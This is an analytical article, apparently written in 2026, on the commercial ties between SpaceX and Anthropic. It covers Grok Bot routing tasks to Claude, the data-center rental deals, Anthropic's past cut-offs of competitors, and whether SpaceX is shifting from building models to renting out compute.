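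By a rough estimate, SpaceX would owe Anthropic far less for Grok Bot's use of Claude than Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX. Grok Bot had 418,000 users in a week in mid-September. If each of them used $20 worth of Claude a month, SpaceX would owe Anthropic $8.4 million a month. At $200 each it would owe $84 million, still less than 3 percent of the $3.1 billion that Anthropic is due to pay every month. Grok Bot has probably grown since September, but at $20 each it would need 155 million users to match Anthropic's payments. SpaceX would also have to pay for Cursor customers' use of Claude, which may cost far more.

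Grok Bot may not have a separate contract for Claude. Cursor was already buying Claude when SpaceX acquired the company, and Grok Bot sends its requests through Cursor's servers. SpaceX could have extended that arrangement or negotiated a new one.

### The rivalry

Musk called Anthropic "evil" less than three months before renting it Colossus 1, according to Krietzberg in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* Both companies had practical reasons to make the deal anyway. Anthropic couldn't keep up with demand for Claude and had tightened its usage limits, which it loosened when it announced the deal. SpaceX had more chips than Grok needed and was about to sell shares to the public.

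The competition continued after the deal. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays a report by The Information about Musk's first meeting with all of Cursor's staff, in mid-August. According to five unnamed insiders, Musk praised Anthropic and told the staff that his AI company had "fallen behind", that he wasn't used to losing, and that Grok badly needed to catch up.

Pearl also cites an April Bloomberg report that xAI staff frequently used Claude, a competitor's product, to write code.

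Cursor was also both a customer and a competitor of Anthropic. Claude had been one of the most popular models in Cursor since 2024, so Anthropic was one of its main suppliers. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, which competes with Cursor for programmers. When SpaceX bought Cursor, it took over a business that depended partly on a competitor's model.

### Could Anthropic cut off Grok Bot?

Anthropic has withdrawn Claude from competitors before. In June 2025 it cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it gave Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company got less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Claude returned to Windsurf after OpenAI's purchase fell through and another company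 bought Windsurf.

That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service by using Claude Code. It still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarks and safety tests.

In January 2026, employees at Musk's xAI found that Claude no longer worked for them in Cursor. In a message published by the journalist Kylie Robison, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told them that Cursor had described this as a new Anthropic policy for major competitors. Nine months later, Musk announced that Claude would work inside one of his company's products.

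Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product, train a competing model or resell the service without Anthropic's approval. Grok Bot arguably competes with Anthropic's own agents, so either Anthropic has approved Grok Bot's use of Claude or it doesn't enforce the rule against products like this one. Anthropic had sold Claude to Cursor for years while competing with it.

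The ban on training is a more likely source of conflict. If a Grok Bot user hasn't opted out of training, SpaceXSI could use their conversations to improve Grok, and Claude's answers would then help train a competing model. SpaceXSI could avoid this by leaving those answers out of its training data, but it hasn't said whether it does.

Anthropic could also put pressure on Grok Bot without cutting it off. It could raise the price of Opus 5.5, which would reduce SpaceXSI's margin unless SpaceXSI charged users more. It could limit how many requests SpaceXSI may send at busy times. Or it could keep its newest models for its own products for a few weeks, so that anyone who wanted them would have to leave Grok Bot.

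None of this would stop Grok Bot from working, because SpaceXSI could move the tasks to other models. Some users might notice worse work, but SpaceXSI would still have their accounts and payment details, and Anthropic wouldn't know whom to contact.

If Anthropic withdrew Claude from everything SpaceX owns, the loss of Cursor subscribers would probably hurt SpaceX more than any damage to Grok Bot. Cursor's customers choose Claude by name and could follow it to Claude Code. Cursor brought in $608 million between August 14 and the end of September, an annual rate of about $4.6 billion.

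Anthropic has its own reasons to keep selling Claude to SpaceX, which, unlike Windsurf and OpenAI, rents it a data center. Either company can end the computing agreements on the same notice, and a dispute over a comparatively small Claude contract could put them at risk.

### Computing ties them more closely

Anthropic would find it hard to replace SpaceX quickly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in one quarter, almost exactly what Customer B paid SpaceX in the third quarter. It forecasts that Anthropic's longer-term suppliers, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, will provide about $45.8 billion of computing in the year to September 2027. A year of SpaceX's capacity at the December rate would cost $37 billion. Short-term capacity is more expensive, so SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing is smaller than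 its share of the spending.

Anthropic has signed enough other deals to eventually need SpaceX less. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, plus up to $86 billion to two smaller firms, Nscale and Lambda. But either side could end the SpaceX agreements in the spring of 2027, before much of the replacement capacity is ready. Another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements can be terminated or depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising the money to build.

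Financing is an obstacle for some of these suppliers. Nscale and Lambda are neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips, often bought with borrowed money. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding AI data centers for companies without other substantial revenue, and 杨's *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光* quotes his prediction that few of more than 200 neoclouds would survive. Musk has an interest in saying this because SpaceX competes with neoclouds and also earns money from its Starlink internet service. But if he is even partly right, Anthropic has more reason to stay in Memphis.

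SpaceX also depends on Anthropic, although in June it told the SEC that it wasn't "substantially dependent" on the agreements, because it could easily rent the chips to someone else or use them for its own models. Anthropic's payments are due to rise from about $5.0 billion in the third quarter to $9.3 billion a quarter at the December rate. Google's payments, which started in October, add $2.8 billion. If the rest of SpaceX's revenue stays the same, Anthropic will account for about 43 percent of the total.

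Finding another tenant for that much capacity could take time. Musk says Google wants more (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*), but Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. SpaceX could lose both of its big tenants in the same year, while still paying for new data centers. Its capital spending in the third quarter was $19.6 billion, more than its revenue.

Each company could harm the other much more by ending the computing deal than by ending the sale of Claude. If Anthropic withdrew Claude from Grok Bot, SpaceX would send some tasks to another model. If SpaceX took back its data centers, Anthropic might have to ration Claude for all its customers again.

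### Is SpaceX becoming an infrastructure company?

Dellinger argues in Gizmodo that opening Grok Bot to other models suggests SpaceX is looking beyond the race to build the best model and might instead supply data centers to the companies in that race. Dellinger adds that letting Anthropic do the computing would almost certainly be cheaper than running everything through Grok.

Some of what Musk has told employees supports this. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026) relays a New York Times report of November 23 in which Musk said SpaceX was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and would earn more by renting out capacity than by using all of it for its own AI. In August he had briefly renamed a chat group of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". (Compute is the industry's word for computing capacity.)

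SpaceX also rents computing capacity to several companies. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, under an agreement that runs to June 2029. Reflection AI, a developer of open models, trained its Beam model on Colossus, as Musk confirmed just before he announced the Grok Bot change. In November SpaceX announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centers in Arizona and Texas.

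Rental income has sharply improved the finances of SpaceX's AI business. The business lost $2.47 billion in the first quarter, before Anthropic began renting, and $1.26 billion in the second, according to Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion* (2026). It made its first profit in the third quarter.

Some reports overstate how much of SpaceX's revenue comes from rent. A summary of Udinmwen's article puts it at more than half. The New York Times, as relayed by IT之家, attributes that share to the whole AI unit, which also sells Grok subscriptions and owns Cursor. The third-quarter results support the Times figure. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that the AI unit brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.6 billion in revenue, or 52 percent.

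*SpaceX“神秘大客户”揭晓* (黄, 2026) reports that the category containing the cloud agreements, Cursor and Grok brought in $7.02 billion. Without Cursor's $608 million, that leaves $6.41 billion, or 44 percent of SpaceX's revenue, and some of it came from Grok. Rent alone therefore made up between 34.5 percent, which is Anthropic's share, and 44 percent. "More than half" was wrong for the third quarter but may soon be right, since rent could reach about 56 percent with Anthropic and Google both paying full price from December.

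Sending work to Claude could save SpaceX money, but Dellinger's claim that it "almost certainly" does is too strong. Google's rental price works out to about $8,400 per chip per month, and Anthropic's June price to about $3,800, perhaps for older chips. If SpaceX can find a tenant at Google's price, each chip that runs Grok costs it $8,400 a month in lost rent. The supplier job, checking a year of emails and contracts for overcharges, would cost $10 on Opus 5.5 at list price without caching. A chip running Grok would have to do more than about 840 of these jobs a month, or 28 a day, to be cheaper than renting out the chip and paying for Claude. It might well do that many, because one chip can work on many requests at once.

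### Evidence that SpaceX still wants to build models

SpaceX told investors from the start that it was both developing its own AI models and selling computing capacity. A prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026) says the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while selling "select compute capacity" to others. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the prospectus, predicts that control of chips, data centers and power will decide the future of AI, but also presents Grok as one of the world's most advanced models. Renting out chips was compatible with the company's plans for Grok in May, five months before Grok Bot began routing tasks to other companies' models.

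The original lease terms also suggest that SpaceX wanted to be able to take its chips back. Musk wrote on May 28 that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had requested the short notice period. A company that only wanted to lease out chips would normally prefer a longer commitment. But SpaceX had another reason to emphasize the short notice period, which it cited a few days later to argue that it didn't have to file the agreements with the SEC. By October the two companies had agreed that neither could give notice before January 2027, which made SpaceX look more like a company that only wanted to lease out chips.

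The $60 billion purchase of Cursor is the best evidence against a retreat from model-building, because Musk wanted Cursor's staff to help him catch up. A company leaving the model business would have little need for their help with training, although it might still want Cursor's customers.

Musk's prediction that Grok 5 would overtake every competitor is weaker evidence, because he gave up nothing by making it. The name change to SpaceXSI is also weaker evidence.

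Even Musk's harshest comments to his engineers can be used to argue either that he had given up on Grok or that he hadn't. According to IT之家, he warned that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind could lose their job, and made some engineers justify their use of chips every week. If he had given up on Grok, he could have rented those chips out without asking for weekly reports. He seems to have wanted better models from fewer chips, now that each chip had a market price.

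SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 after May and was still spending heavily on the race to develop models in the autumn, even though it was behind. In May, it had been reasonable to think, as the Global X investment analyst Tejas Dessai did in Krietzberg's article, that the race might already be over and that SpaceX was "doubling down on what is working".

### Owning the agent

The router also fits a different strategy, in which SpaceX tries to own the agent people work through, whichever model is behind it. Suppose the café owner has spent six months teaching a Bot which suppliers to trust and setting up a dozen routines. Moving to another company's agent would mean redoing much of that work, but if SpaceXSI replaces Claude with Grok or a Google model, the owner keeps everything and may not notice the change.

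This would explain several choices that don't help SpaceX rent out chips. SpaceXSI hides the model's name, so satisfied users credit Grok Bot. It charges users the same per token when a task goes to Claude, and it kept other companies' models in Cursor after renaming it Grok Build.

Microsoft has had a similar arrangement with Anthropic since 2025. It sells Anthropic computing capacity, develops its own models and offers Claude inside Copilot, its assistant for office work. Few people took this as a sign that Microsoft was giving up on software. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft already had hundreds of millions of Office users when it added Claude, while Grok Bot was two months old.

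SpaceX probably wants both to own the agent and to rent out chips, and the two are compatible. Renting out chips accounts for most of SpaceX's recent revenue growth, but it doesn't explain very well why SpaceX would put Claude in Grok Bot, since a company that only rented out chips wouldn't need an agent. At most, the router frees some chips to rent out. The wish to own the agent explains the router more directly, because an agent with a weaker model would lose users to competitors.

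Claude may also be a stopgap. If Musk believes his prediction about Grok 5, it makes sense to keep users happy with Claude until Grok 5 is ready and then move their work to it.

Future events could help to separate these explanations:

| Event | If SpaceX mainly wants to rent out chips | If it mainly wants to own the agent | If Claude is a stopgap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 5 matches Claude | Keeps most chips rented and continues to buy Claude | Uses whichever model suits each task | Moves nearly all tasks to Grok |
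| Anthropic gives up its chips | Looks for another tenant | Keeps the chips Grok Bot needs and rents out the rest | Uses many of them to train Grok |
| Grok Bot loses money on Claude | Cuts back Grok Bot | Accepts losses to gain users | Accepts losses until Grok 5 is ready |

SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in the second quarter. If it published how much of that it keeps for training and running Grok, investors could see whether model development is shrinking or the rental business is growing faster. If it also published the share of Grok Bot tasks that go to Claude before and after the release of Grok 5, they could see whether Claude was a temporary replacement.

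Revenue is a poor guide to SpaceX's intentions because a tenant starts paying billions as soon as the chips are available, whereas an agent may need years to build up subscribers. Rent could therefore dominate SpaceX's accounts for some time even if Musk cares more about Grok Bot. A better indication will come in January 2027, when either company can give notice on the first of the two computing agreements. If SpaceX gave notice while other tenants were still willing to pay, it would be giving up rent to get its chips back, most likely for Grok.
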